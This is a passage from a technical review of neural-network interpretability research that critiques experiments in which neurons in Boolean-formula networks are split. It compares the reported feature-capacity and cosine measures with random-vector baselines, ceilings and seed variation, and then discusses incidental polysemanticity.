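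The paper also does not explain how it gets one vector per clause for the capacity calculation. The features are clauses, but the first layer's weight matrix has one column per input, so eight clauses give 32 columns, four for each clause. The simplest choice is to add each clause's four columns, as in the earlier examples of grouped inputs. The paper says that W in the capacity formula stands for the model's activations, and that these are the same as the weight matrix in the Boolean setting, but this is true only before the bias and the ReLU.

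The results are consistent with one feature vector per clause. With three clauses, the random split has a total of 2.78. If each of the 12 inputs were a feature, a random split with equal weights would have a total between 7 and 8, because the split sends inputs from the same clause to different neurons (own calculation). Trained weights are not equal, but the totals stay below the number of clauses in all eight settings, which would be a coincidence if the features were inputs.

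The cosine does not require that choice, because it compares the neurons' weights for individual inputs. The paper does not mention absolute values, which suggests that the cosines are signed, but the published averages are all positive, so they could have come from either signed or absolute values.

Within each row, both kinds of split raise the capacity and lower the cosine, as Kong and colleagues expected. Across rows, the dense network's total capacity rises from 1.90 with three clauses to 7.70 with 32, even though the pressure for superposition also increases. The capacity per clause falls from 0.63 to 0.24 (own calculation). The paper's statement that higher total capacity means less superposition can therefore hold only for comparisons between networks with the same number of features.

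### Width and the gain in accuracy

Kong and colleagues also varied the number of neurons while keeping the number of clauses at eight. Splitting improved accuracy and raised capacity most in the narrowest networks, and less as the dense network grew wider. Neuron cosine similarity fell in all but one setting across their two sweeps, one over width and the other over the number of clauses.

A variant of the experiment shows how the accuracies change with width. In this version, the network first passes the inputs through an additional linear layer, which it trains together with the classifier. Because this layer mixes the inputs, the experimenters could not split the classifier by clause. Instead, they grouped the classifier's inputs by clustering the rows of the Gram matrix, and compared this "Gram split" with a random one. Dense networks received 50 epochs of training, and split networks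 received 25 before the split and 25 after it. The table gives average accuracies over ten trials, in per cent:

| Original neurons | Dense | Gram split | Random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70.3 | 78.2 | 76.3 |
| 8 | 80.2 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| 16 | 87.1 | 91.9 | 92.2 |
| 32 | 91.6 | 94.6 | 94.4 |

Here the dense networks were trained for as many epochs as the split ones, so longer training can't explain the gains. The gain from a Gram split falls from 7.9 percentage points with four neurons to 3.0 with 32 (own calculation). Splitting helps a little even with four times as many neurons as clauses.

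The effect of adding clauses is less regular. In the original experiment with eight neurons, the relative gain in accuracy grew with the number of clauses up to about 16, then levelled off or declined. Kong and colleagues suggest that even the wider networks could not separate so many clauses. In the variant with the additional layer, the gain from a random split varied between 4.3 and 7.4 points as the number of clauses rose from 4 to 32, without a steady trend (own calculation). The experiments on width therefore give stronger support than those on the number of clauses to the claim that splitting helps more when superposition is worse.

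Kong and colleagues divided each measure's value after splitting by its value in the dense network. They then fitted straight lines that predict the relative gain in accuracy from this ratio across different widths, with separate lines for α = 2 and α = 4. They found strong relationships for both measures, which they interpret as evidence that lower interference goes with better performance and as an insight into why expansion works.

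Width alone could produce this relationship. Accuracy has more room to improve in narrow networks, and the measures also change more there, so accuracy gains and changes in the measures would be correlated across widths even if neither affected the other. A better test would compare networks with the same width and expansion factor and check whether those with higher capacity are also more accurate.

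The gains in capacity and accuracy also differ somewhat in the experiments that vary the number of clauses. The clause split multiplies total capacity by 1.77 with 8 clauses, 1.93 with 15, 2.28 with 25 and 2.19 with 32 (own calculations). This factor is larger beyond 16 clauses, where the gain in accuracy no longer grows. The regressions cover only changes in width, so they do not include these settings.

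### Why a broken clause can score as well as a whole one

Clause splits and random splits have similar scores on both measures. With eight clauses, total capacity is 6.98 for clause splits and 6.85 for random splits, and random splits have the higher capacity in three of the eight settings. Yet clause splits are consistently more accurate in the original Boolean experiments.

Kong and colleagues conclude that random splits work because they reduce collisions between features, and that assigning each clause precisely matters less. That would explain why a random split beats the dense network, but not why a clause split does better still, since the measures barely differ between the two splits.

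Total capacity and neuron cosine can be the same whether each clause is computed by one neuron or divided between two. Consider an example with two clauses of four inputs each, where a clause's vector is the sum of the weight columns for its four inputs. In one layer, the first neuron has a weight of 1 for every input of the first clause, and the second neuron does the same for the second clause. The clause vectors are (4, 0) and (0, 4). In another layer, four neurons each have a weight of 1 for two inputs of the same clause, so each clause is divided between two neurons. The clause vectors are (2, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 2). In both layers, the clauses' total capacity is 2 and every neuron cosine is 0.

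The first layer can solve the task with a suitable bias, as shown earlier. The second can't, whatever its biases and output weights. Consider four examples, where "full" means that both inputs of a pair are on and "half" means that only the first of them is:

| First clause, pairs 1 and 2 | Second clause, pairs 1 and 2 | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full, full | Half, half | 1 |
| Half, half | Full, full | 1 |
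| Full, half | Full, half | 0 |
| Half, full | Half, full | 0 |

Each neuron receives one pair. That pair is full once and half once across the two examples with answer 1, and likewise across the two with answer 0. Before the sigmoid, the network's output is a constant plus one term for each neuron, so the outputs for the two answer-1 examples have the same sum as those for the two answer-0 examples. The network therefore can't put both answer-1 outputs above a threshold and both answer-0 outputs below it (own derivation).

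Both measures give this layer a perfect score because they depend only on whether the clause vectors overlap and whether the neurons share weights, not on whether any neuron receives all the inputs it needs to recognise a complete clause. Treating the eight inputs as the features would be even more misleading, since total capacity would then be 4 for the layer that can't solve the task and 2 for the layer that can (own calculation).

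### Counting collisions

Kong and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for random splits. They say a neuron covers a clause if it is connected to all of the clause's inputs, and they count one collision for each pair of clauses that a neuron covers. In the dense network every neuron covers every clause, so with eight neurons and eight clauses, each neuron covers 28 pairs, for a total of 224 collisions.

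After a random expansion, each neuron has connections from a fraction 1/α of the inputs. Two clauses of k inputs each have 2k inputs between them, and the chance that a neuron is connected to all of them is about α^(−2k). There are α times as many neurons as before, so the expected number of collisions falls by a factor of

α × α^(−2k) = α^(−(2k−1))

For clauses of four inputs and α = 2, this factor is 1/128. The approximation assumes many inputs. With 32 inputs, the exact factor is about 1/409, which leaves an average of 0.55 collisions in the whole layer (own calculations).

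If a clause split divides each original neuron's eight clauses equally between two new neurons, each new neuron covers four clauses and therefore six pairs. By the same count, the 16 neurons have 96 collisions in total, far more than after a random split (own calculation). If these collisions determined accuracy, random splits should do much better than clause splits, but they do worse. The count excludes broken clauses, even when a neuron still receives three of the four inputs from each of two clauses.

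The argument does include a safeguard against broken clauses. For a network to learn the formula, Kong and colleagues require at least one neuron to cover each clause. They show that the chance of missing any clause stays below ε if the number of original neurons is greater than

α^(k−1) ln(N/ε)

where N is the number of clauses. For eight clauses, α = 2 and a 5% risk, this requires 41 neurons before the split. For α = 4, it requires 325 (own calculations). The main example has eight, so the guarantee does not apply to it. A random expansion of the kind in the argument would leave an average of about 3.5 of the eight clauses without a neuron that covers them (own calculation). The network nevertheless reached 88.7%, so it evidently gets many answers right without a neuron for every clause.

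Kong and colleagues also measured collisions in trained networks with a different method. For each test example, they identified the satisfied clause and traced the connections that contributed to the hidden layer's activations. The collision rate is the share of connections that two or more clauses use. Clause splits generally had a lower rate than dense networks, though the authors say the difference was not large in every setting.

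The collision rate has an advantage over both weight measures because it depends on what the network does with real examples. But it also depends on which other inputs are on in those examples. The clauses have no inputs in common, so a connection from an input can be shared only if examples that satisfy one clause also have inputs from another clause switched on. Changing how many extra inputs the generator switches on could therefore change the collision rate even if the network stays the same.

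### Recovering the clauses from the weights

If splitting makes the features easier to separate, the clauses should also be easier to find without knowing them in advance. Kong and colleagues tested this by applying k-means, a standard clustering method, to the Gram matrix and comparing the resulting groups of inputs with the true clauses.

They scored the groups by pairwise agreement and by the adjusted Rand index. Pairwise agreement is the share of input pairs that are either together in both the clusters and the clauses or apart in both. It can be high by chance, since most pairs contain inputs from different clauses. Assigning 32 inputs at random to eight groups gives about 80% agreement (own calculation). The adjusted Rand index corrects for this, so random groups score about 0 on average and a perfect recovery scores 1.

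Clause splits scored higher than dense networks on both measures in every setting, most clearly at small and medium widths. As dense networks grew wider, their scores improved and approached those of the clause splits. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the wider networks having enough neurons to represent every clause fully.

The clause split has an advantage in this test because the experimenters built it from the true clauses. Inputs of the same clause always stay together. With eight clauses divided equally between two new neurons, inputs of different clauses stay together only three times in seven (own calculation), and when they are separated, neither new neuron contributes to their dot product. The mask therefore already contained some of the structure that the clustering finds, and the test can't show how much of it the network learned.

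Random splits contain no such information, so they are a better guide to whether widening alone makes features easier to find. In the main example, the clauses were less clear in the random split's Gram matrix than in the clause split's, even though the two kinds of split usually have similar capacities and cosines. Kong and colleagues call both the collision and the clustering analyses preliminary, and say they meant expansion as a way to study how width affects interference, not as a method for interpreting networks.

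## The Boolean results compared with ceilings, chance and variation between seeds

In the tables of Kong and colleagues, splitting the neurons of a Boolean network raises total capacity and lowers the mean neuron cosine in every row. Both measures would have changed somewhat whatever the networks learned. A wider layer has a higher capacity ceiling, random vectors overlap less when they have more dimensions, and the mask removes overlap between neurons before retraining starts. Networks trained from different random starting weights (seeds) also differ. One can calculate most of these effects without training a network, and together they account for much of what the tables show.

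### Ceilings

Total capacity can't exceed the rank of W, so it can't exceed the number of neurons or the number of feature vectors. The dense networks have eight neurons, so their ceiling rises with the number of clauses until it reaches eight. The split networks presumably have 32 neurons, since their highest total suggests α = 4. No row has more than 32 clauses, so the ceiling after splitting is always the number of clauses.

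The table compares the reported totals with these ceilings (own calculations). For the clause split, capacity per clause equals the share of the ceiling reached.

| Clauses | Ceiling, dense | Share of ceiling, dense | Capacity per clause, dense | Capacity per clause, clause split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 63% | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 6 | 48% | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 8 | 49% | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 8 | 60% | 0.48 | 0.79 |
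| 15 | 8 | 70% | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 8 | 73% | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 25 | 8 | 78% | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 32 | 8 | 96% | 0.24 | 0.53 |

The dense network's total capacity rises with the number of clauses, while its capacity per clause falls. Capacity per clause is therefore safer for comparing networks with different numbers of features.

Average feature capacity is less useful for comparing networks of different widths. With 32 clauses, no eight-neuron network can average more than 8/32 = 0.25 per clause, so the dense network's 0.24 is almost the highest possible. The split network's 0.53 is more than twice as high, but its ceiling is 1. Dividing each average by its ceiling reverses the ranking, giving 96% for the dense network and 53% for the split one. Judging either figure also requires knowing what a layer of the same width would score with random vectors.

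### Random vectors reach nearly the same totals

Suppose every weight in the d feature vectors is an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the capacity formula by ‖w_i‖² gives

C_i = ‖w_i‖² / (‖w_i‖² + Σ_{j≠i} (ŵ_i · w_j)²)

where ŵ_i is w_i scaled to length 1. The squared length ‖w_i‖² is a sum of m squared weights, so it averages m. Each ŵ_i · w_j is the component of one random vector along the direction of another. It has variance 1, so its square averages 1, and there are d − 1 of these squares. A feature's capacity is therefore about m/(m + d − 1), and the total is about

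dm / (m + d − 1)

For normally distributed weights this is the exact average, because the ratio follows a beta distribution with that mean (own derivation). Other distributions should give similar values. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) derives the expected sum of all squared overlaps for random weights with mean 0. This sum depends on the distribution only through the variance and the average fourth power of a weight, and the fourth-power term contributes little in a large layer.

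The formula still applies approximately to a split network, although the network is not fully connected. With α = 4, a clause split connects each clause to only one of the four neurons that replace an original neuron. The clause's vector then has eight non-zero entries instead of 32, so its squared length is a quarter of what it would be without the mask. Two clauses also share a new neuron only about a quarter of the time, so the interference falls by the same factor and the ratio doesn't change. The reasoning for a random split is slightly different but gives the same approximation (own calculations).

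The next table sets the formula beside all eight rows of reported totals. The columns for random vectors are own calculations.

| Clauses | Dense, reported | Random vectors, m = 8 | Clause split, reported | Random split, reported | Random vectors, m = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.90 | 2.40 | 2.74 | 2.78 | 2.82 |
| 6 | 2.91 | 3.69 | 5.48 | 5.27 | 5.19 |
| 8 | 3.94 | 4.27 | 6.98 | 6.85 | 6.56 |
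| 10 | 4.82 | 4.71 | 7.85 | 7.83 | 7.80 |
| 15 | 5.58 | 5.45 | 10.79 | 10.90 | 10.43 |
| 20 | 5.81 | 5.93 | 13.07 | 12.00 | 12.55 |
| 25 | 6.22 | 6.25 | 14.21 | 15.00 | 14.29 |
| 32 | 7.70 | 6.56 | 16.87 | 13.80 | 16.25 |

Of the 24 reported totals, 19 are within 7% of the value the formula gives for random vectors. With 10 clauses, for example, the formula gives 4.7 before splitting and 7.8 after, and the reported values are 4.8 before splitting and about 7.8 after either kind of split. The formula has no adjustable parameters, and its only inputs are the number of clauses and the number of neurons.

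For clause splits, the expected values are closer still to the reported ones if the calculation assumes that clauses are divided evenly among the new neurons. Two clauses then share a neuron slightly less than a quarter of the time, and the expected totals for 8, 20 and 32 clauses become 7.1, 13.3 and 17.1 (own calculations), compared with reported values of 7.0, 13.1 and 16.9.

Most of the exceptions are dense networks. Those with three and six clauses score about 21% below random vectors. This may be because a neuron uses four positive weights to detect a clause, so the clause vectors in a small problem may all point in similar directions. The dense network with 32 clauses is 17% above the random value, and the random split with 32 clauses is 15% below it.

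The formula also accounts for the size of the improvement. Splitting random vectors' dimensions four ways multiplies their total by 1.66 with 10 clauses, 1.91 with 15 and 2.29 with 25. For the clause split, the reported totals rise by factors of 1.63, 1.93 and 2.28 (own calculations). The factor grows with the number of clauses because, with or without learning, extra dimensions help most when many vectors share them.

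### What a chance-level total means

Training could have produced higher totals. The toy autoencoders described earlier come close to the ceiling, so one with ten equally important features and eight neurons would have a total near 8. Random vectors would have a total of 4.7, and the dense Boolean network has 4.8. The totals are therefore no evidence that training separated the clause vectors better than chance, before or after the split.

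The weights may still be structured, because very different arrangements can have the same total. Kong and colleagues found recognisable patterns of positive weights for particular clauses, which random weights would rarely contain. They found these patterns by looking at the weight matrices, and the total provides no further evidence for them.

The gains in accuracy are also unaffected, because they were measured on test examples. But the capacity figures do not explain those gains. An untrained network with 32 random neurons would have a total capacity of about 6.6 for eight clauses, close to the clause split's 7.0, and would do no better than guessing. Shi and colleagues point out more generally in their survey that feature capacity does not specify a decoder, its accuracy or whether the network uses the feature.

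Kong and colleagues could reply that random vectors with more room are exactly what they have in mind, since they attribute the gains to fewer collisions and not to precise assignment. This is reasonable, and extra room may well make the task easier to learn. But the rise in capacity would then follow from the number of neurons, which the experimenters set, so it would not be separate evidence for the mechanism. The formula also gives clause splits and random splits almost the same total, which explains their similar scores in most rows.

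In large layers, chance and ceiling are much closer together. When the number of features d exceeds the number of neurons m, random vectors reach a share d/(m + d − 1) of the maximum total capacity, or about two thirds with twice as many features as neurons. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a synthetic test for sparse autoencoders, places 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, where random vectors would already reach 96% (own calculations). The paper also finds that, at practical widths, each vector's largest overlap with any other is essentially as low for random directions as for optimally placed ones. A total capacity near the ceiling is therefore weak evidence of learned structure in a layer with many more features than neurons.

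### What the mask does to the neuron cosine

The mask sets the cosine between neurons from the same original to 0, and it also changes the cosines between neurons from different originals. If two original neurons have cosine c and each is split into α parts of equal length, the α² dot products between parts of the first and parts of the second add up to the original dot product, because each input is counted once. Each part is shorter than its original by a factor of √α, so dividing by the lengths multiplies the sum by α, and the α² cosines add up to αc.

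A layer with h original neurons has h(h − 1)/2 such pairs. After the split there are αh(αh − 1)/2 pairs of neurons in total. The mean signed cosine is therefore multiplied by about

(h − 1) / (αh − 1)

This is 7/31, or 0.23, for eight neurons and α = 4, and 7/15, or 0.47, for α = 2 (own derivation).

For example, eight identical neurons have a mean cosine of 1. If each is split into four in the same way, the layer has four groups of eight identical neurons, and the mean cosine falls to 0.23. The weights keep the same values, and every new neuron still has seven exact copies.

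The table gives the reported cosines, the ratios between them and a baseline for random weights, explained below. The last three columns were calculated for this report.

| Clauses (inputs) | Dense | Clause split | Clause split ÷ dense | Random split ÷ dense | Absolute cosine, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (12) | 0.332 | 0.230 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.230 |
| 6 (24) | 0.382 | 0.173 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.163 |
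| 8 (32) | 0.291 | 0.150 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.141 |
| 10 (40) | 0.257 | 0.137 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.126 |
| 15 (60) | 0.275 | 0.145 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.103 |
| 20 (80) | 0.303 | 0.108 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.089 |
| 25 (100) | 0.312 | 0.134 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.080 |
| 32 (128) | 0.262 | 0.105 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.071 |

All 16 ratios are above 0.23, so if the cosines are signed and α is 4, the mask alone would have lowered the cosines further than the final values show. With eight clauses, it would have lowered the dense network's 0.291 to about 0.07, but the clause split ended at 0.150 (own calculation). Retraining would then have made the neurons more similar. This comparison is approximate because the dense network may have changed after the split and because pruning removes a few weights. Even if α is 2, which raises the baseline to 0.47, only seven of the 16 ratios would be below it.

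If the cosines are absolute, the baseline changes because positive and negative values can't cancel. When the original neurons all tend to point in the same direction, the factor is still about 0.23. When their weights are random with mean 0, splitting doesn't change the typical size of the cosine between parts of different originals. The average falls only because parts of the same original have a cosine of zero, which gives a factor of 28/31, or 0.90 (own calculation). Without knowing whether Kong and colleagues used signed or absolute cosines, one can't say how much of the drop the mask explains.

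The choice also determines what counts as chance. *ABID* (2020), a paper on estimating the dimension of data from angles, proves that the cosine between two random directions in n dimensions has mean 0 and mean square 1/n. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses the same result as a baseline for text embeddings and notes that the distribution is close to normal when n is large. A normal variable with variance 1/n has an average absolute value of

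√(2/(πn))

Here n is the number of inputs to a neuron, not the number of neurons. For random weights, the average signed cosine similarity is 0 in every row, but the average absolute value falls from 0.230 with 12 inputs to 0.071 with 128.

Under the absolute convention, the clause split's cosines are almost at chance in the first four rows. They are 0.230, 0.173, 0.150 and 0.137, compared with 0.230, 0.163, 0.141 and 0.126 for random weights. The dense networks' raw cosines show no clear trend down the table, but their ratio to chance rises from 1.4 with three clauses to 3.7 with 32 (own calculation). Under the signed convention, chance is 0 in every row, so the raw figures need no such correction, and the positive averages mean that the neurons share a common direction.

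### The spread over five trials

Each figure in the tables is an average over five trials with a ± value. For the dense networks, the ± value is 9% to 20% of the average for capacity and 26% to 79% for the cosine (own calculations). The cosine is therefore much noisier, even though it involves fewer choices.

The ± values in the tables are unlabeled. They could be standard deviations, which describe how much the trials differ, or standard errors, which describe the uncertainty of their average. For five trials, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by √5 (about 2.2). Kong and colleagues define the error bars in their figures as one standard error, but that definition may not apply to the tables.

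Whether the ± values are standard deviations or standard errors matters most for the eight-clause row, which has 32 inputs. The mean cosine there is 0.291 ± 0.230 for the dense network and 0.150 ± 0.072 for the clause split. If the ± values are standard deviations, Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal spreads, gives about a 25% chance of a difference at least this large if splitting had no effect. If they are standard errors, the chance is about 60%. Under both readings, the drop in cosine is compatible with chance, but the rise in capacity from 3.94 to 6.98 is far larger than chance would explain (own calculations).

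In the other rows, the significance of the cosine results depends on whether the reported spreads are standard deviations or standard errors. If they are standard deviations, six of the eight drops from dense to clause split pass the usual 5% threshold, one of them narrowly; if they are standard errors, none do. Still, all eight differences have the same sign, which would happen by chance only about once in 128 times if the rows are independent (own calculations). The average cosine almost certainly falls, as expected from the calculation for the mask. A paired comparison of each dense network with its own split version would be more sensitive, but would require the results of individual trials.

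A standard deviation is the more natural reading of ± in the cosine table, because cosines have a limited range. If the dense network's ±0.230 were a standard error, the standard deviation would be 0.51. Five absolute cosines averaging 0.291 can't have a standard deviation above 0.44. Five signed cosines could, but only if the neurons in about two of the five networks were nearly parallel (own calculations).

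The same check reveals a problem in the capacity table. With 32 clauses, the dense network's total is listed as 7.699 ± 1.029. No network with eight neurons can exceed 8, and five values of at most 8 that average 7.699 can't have a standard deviation above 0.67 (own calculation). Reading the ± as a standard error makes the conflict worse. Either at least one trial exceeded the ceiling, which the formula rules out, or the ± has some other meaning, or the row contains an error. This row also has the dense network's largest excess over random vectors, so neither that excess nor the network's 96% share of the ceiling is a safe basis for any conclusion.

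Selection may affect the main example as well. The training procedure in the appendix runs five trials and returns the network with the highest test accuracy. The tables contain averages, so this selection does not bias them, but it is unclear from the paper whether the accuracies in the main example come from single runs or from the best of five.

### Different seeds, different arrangements

The total can be stable across networks that differ greatly. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, trained pairs of toy autoencoders that differed only in their seeds. The networks had 8, 16 or 32 neurons to represent 64 features, each with its own importance and active on 10% of inputs. A feature counted as shared if the product of its vector lengths in the two networks was at least 1.

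At eight neurons, the two networks had few features in common. The overlap grew with width, and at 32 neurons both networks represented nearly all 64 features. Using only the shared features, Longon and colleagues then looked for the best match between the two networks' neurons, based on the correlation of their weights. For almost all neurons, even the best match had a correlation below 0.5, so the networks had combined the same features differently.

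Part of this difference could be a rotation, which would change the neurons but leave every capacity the same. Liu and colleagues found more than a rotation in a related model. They trained pairs of encoders from different seeds to store the same sparse features so that a matching decoder could recover them. The two encoders in each pair ended with different Gram matrices, WᵀW, which a rotation would have left unchanged, so the features must overlap differently in the two networks.

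Total capacity is a poor guide to how similar two encoders' Gram matrices are. Liu and colleagues compare two Gram matrices by their cosine similarity, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers. For two independent random encoders with eight neurons and 32 features, their formula gives about 0.2, even though both encoders have an expected total capacity of 6.56 (own calculations).

None of these experiments used the Boolean task, but they suggest a gap in its results. In the main example, the dense network had clear codes for clauses 2, 4, 6 and 7. Another seed might have favoured the other four clauses, and the averages over five trials would look the same. Publishing all eight capacities for each trial would show whether the same clauses always do badly. If they do, that would suggest that the data is the cause, whereas different clauses each time would suggest the starting weights.

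### Width as a common cause

The previous section noted that width alone could make accuracy gains correlate with changes in capacity and cosine, as they do in Kong and colleagues' regressions. We can use the formula for random vectors to test how strong a correlation width alone would produce.

With eight clauses and α = 4, splitting multiplies the expected total capacity of random vectors by 1.91 for four original neurons, 1.54 for eight, 1.30 for 16 and 1.16 for 32. These factors depend only on the widths. Kong and colleagues list accuracies for eleven widths between 4 and 32 in the variant of the experiment with an additional layer. Across these widths, a straight-line fit against the capacity factor explains 95% of the variation in the relative accuracy gain from a Gram split, whether α is 4 or 2 (own calculations).

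The cosine gives a similar result. With α = 4, the masking factor (h − 1)/(αh − 1) rises only from 0.20 at four neurons to 0.24 at 32, yet it explains 94% of the variation (own calculation). Neither quantity contains any information about a trained network. Almost any number that changes smoothly with width, most quickly in narrow networks, would fit about as well. One should therefore expect a close fit in the published regressions even if interference has no effect on accuracy.

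In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and evaluated over 40 measures meant to predict how well networks perform on new data. They warned that if an experiment varies only one or two settings, such as width or batch size, the setting may change both the measure and the outcome without the measure influencing the outcome. They recommended varying many settings and checking the ranking of networks separately for each one.

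They illustrated the danger with an imaginary measure that tracks a network's depth perfectly and is otherwise random. Its rank correlation with performance across all their networks was 0.362, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. When they compared networks that differed in one setting at a time and averaged over the settings, the correlation fell to 0.11. They also used a stricter test of whether the measure still gives information about performance once the settings are known.

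For the Boolean networks, this means comparing trials with the same width, number of clauses and expansion factor, as suggested earlier. Five trials per setting are too few for a reliable answer in any one setting, but one could subtract each setting's average from its trials and pool the remaining differences across settings.

Alternatively, one could change the measure directly by varying the strength of Kong and colleagues' optional penalty on overlapping neurons at a fixed width. Jiang and colleagues point out that such a penalty can also make a network harder to train. A failure to improve would therefore not show that the measure is irrelevant.

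One of Kong and colleagues' own controls separates width from reduced overlap, though on photographs from CIFAR-100 and not on the Boolean task. It has as many neurons and non-zero weights as a split network, but each new neuron draws its inputs independently. Neurons with the same original can therefore share inputs, and some inputs may be lost to all of them. The table gives test accuracies in per cent, averaged over ten trials:

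| Original neurons | Dense | Widened, inputs may be shared | Random split, no shared inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7 | 51.0 | 50.9 |
| 8 | 57.8 | 64.8 | 65.8 |
| 16 | 69.7 | 71.8 | 72.8 |
| 32 | 76.4 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that widening alone is not enough and that keeping the inputs separate is what matters. This is correct for 32 neurons, where the control does slightly worse than the dense network. But the gains are largest in narrow networks, where the control achieves almost all of them. With four neurons it matches the random split, and with eight it achieves 7.0 of the 8.0 points gained (own calculation).

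The control should also have a higher neuron cosine at the start of retraining. Two copies of the same neuron that each keep a random 1/α of its inputs have a cosine of about 1/α, while a split always gives 0 (own calculation). If that difference persisted after retraining, the four-neuron networks would have the same accuracy at different levels of overlap, which would be evidence against the cosine as an explanation. The paper reports no cosines for the control.

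## Networks with more neurons than they need

The Boolean networks in the last two sections were narrow, so a lack of neurons could explain both their overlapping features and their errors. In a layer with at least as many neurons as features, every feature could have its own neuron. Training often produces overlap even in these wide layers, and there a high capacity or a low neuron cosine no longer reliably correlates with better performance.

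### Two features on one neuron by chance

In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) describe what they call incidental polysemanticity. Random starting weights can favour the same neuron for two unrelated features, and regularisation or noise in the network then keeps them together. A preliminary report on the same work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, derives how this happens with regularisation.

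The network is the toy autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues without biases, with d features and m neurons, where m is at least d. In each training example exactly one feature is on, with value 1, so the hidden state for feature i is simply its vector w_i. Training also penalises the sum of the absolute activations, with strength λ. Feature i then contributes

(1 − ‖w_i‖²)² + Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(w_i · w_j)² + λ‖w_i‖₁

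to the loss, where ‖w_i‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights in w_i. The first term pulls the vector's length towards 1, the second pushes apart vectors less than 90 degrees from each other, and the third shrinks every weight.

The first and third terms together leave each feature with a single neuron. The first term makes each weight grow in proportion to its size, while the third, the penalty, shrinks all weights at the same rate. Weights above a threshold of λ/(1 − ‖w_i‖²) therefore grow, and the others fall to zero. As more weights reach zero, the length of the feature's weight vector approaches 1 and the threshold rises. After a training time of about 1/λ, only one weight is left. The remaining weight is usually the one that started largest.

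Two features have their largest starting weights on the same neuron with probability 1/m. If those weights have the same sign, the second term shrinks them, and at least one of the features has to settle on another neuron. If the signs are opposite, the dot product is negative, the ReLU returns 0, and nothing drives the features apart. There are d(d − 1)/2 pairs of features, and half of the collisions have opposite signs, so the expected number of shared neurons is

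d(d − 1)/(4m)

or roughly d²/4m. In experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, the number of polysemantic neurons followed this trend, and the constant of 1/4 was fairly accurate. Extra width therefore removes collisions only slowly. With 256 features, the expected number drops below one only when the layer has more than 16,320 neurons (own calculation).

A reader objected in the comments that the result probably depends on never having two features on at once. Two features that share a neuron cancel when both are on, so sharing would be harmful if they often occurred together. The reader predicted that polysemanticity would then fall sharply, perhaps to zero. The authors replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together, but agreed that the effect should be tested.

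Co-occurrence would probably have to act early in training. Once an idle neuron's weights are all zero, a small change to one of them doesn't affect the output, because the decoder multiplies it by another of the neuron's weights, which is still zero. The penalty then pushes the changed weight back to zero, so neither feature can move to that neuron gradually (own derivation).

The penalty also helps, because without it the feature vectors could rotate freely and most neurons would respond to many features. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) found that too weak a penalty on activations made networks more polysemantic, while too strong a penalty hurt performance on the task. Networks that started with negative biases and had no penalty were about as monosemantic as the best penalised network and reached a lower loss. The final arrangement therefore depends on how the network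 is initialised as well as on the loss function.

### Capacity and cosine for a shared neuron

Two features that share a neuron have a capacity of 1/2 each instead of 1, so each shared neuron lowers the total by 1 from its ceiling, which is the number of features d when m is at least d. For 256 features, the expected totals are as follows (own calculations, with the formula for random vectors from the previous section):

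| Neurons | Expected shared neurons | Total capacity after training | Total capacity of random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 192 | 128 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 240 | 205 |
| 4,096 | 4 | 252 | 241 |

Total capacity is easier to interpret here than in a narrow layer, where it can reach its maximum whether or not features overlap. With enough neurons, the total equals d only if every feature has a non-zero vector perpendicular to all the others. A lower total means that some features overlap or are missing, and the individual capacities are needed to tell which.

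The neuron cosine does not detect the sharing. No two active neurons respond to the same feature, so all their cosines are 0. An idle neuron whose weights are exactly zero has no defined cosine. If the idle neurons keep tiny random weights, the mean absolute cosine for 256 neurons is about 0.02, and this comes entirely from the idle neurons (own calculation).

Whether the shared neurons count as superposition depends on whether idle neurons count as dimensions. The 256 features outnumber the 192 neurons in use, but not the 256 in the layer. Shi and colleagues note that one can't tell why features mix from polysemantic responses alone. *Incidental polysemanticity* leaves open whether one can tell avoidable sharing from necessary sharing by looking only at the trained network. In this toy model one can, because some neurons are idle while others are shared, which shows that the sharing was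 avoidable.

The report also suggests a remedy it did not test: duplicate a shared neuron, halve the output weights of both copies, add a little noise to their input weights and continue training, so that each copy might take over one feature. The splitting procedure of Kong and colleagues is similar, but it separates the inputs immediately. Breaking up accidental collisions could therefore be one reason splitting helped even in networks with four times as many neurons as clauses.

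### Overlapping codes with neurons to spare

In Boolean networks, one neuron can serve many more than two features. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit trained a network with 16 neurons on a formula with eight clauses, each requiring two of the 16 inputs to be on. The network had enough neurons to give each clause two of its own, but the clauses still used overlapping codes, the shared sets of neurons introduced earlier.

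*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* uses a theory called feature channel coding to explain how such a network computes. In its simplest form, every neuron in a clause's code has a weight of 1 for each of the clause's two inputs and a bias of −1, so it outputs ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1), which is 1 if both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. All neurons in the code do this same computation, and the next layer adds up their outputs.

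A neuron shared by two clauses' codes also fires when one input from each clause is on. This false signal comes only from the shared neurons, while a satisfied clause activates its whole code. In the trained network, the code for the clause of inputs 3 and 11 had six neurons. Inputs 3 and 4 belong to different clauses, whose codes shared only two neurons. Another neuron, with a negative output weight, helped cancel the remaining false signal. Its weights for inputs 3 and 4 were both positive, but its weight for input 11 was negative and offset the weight for input 3.

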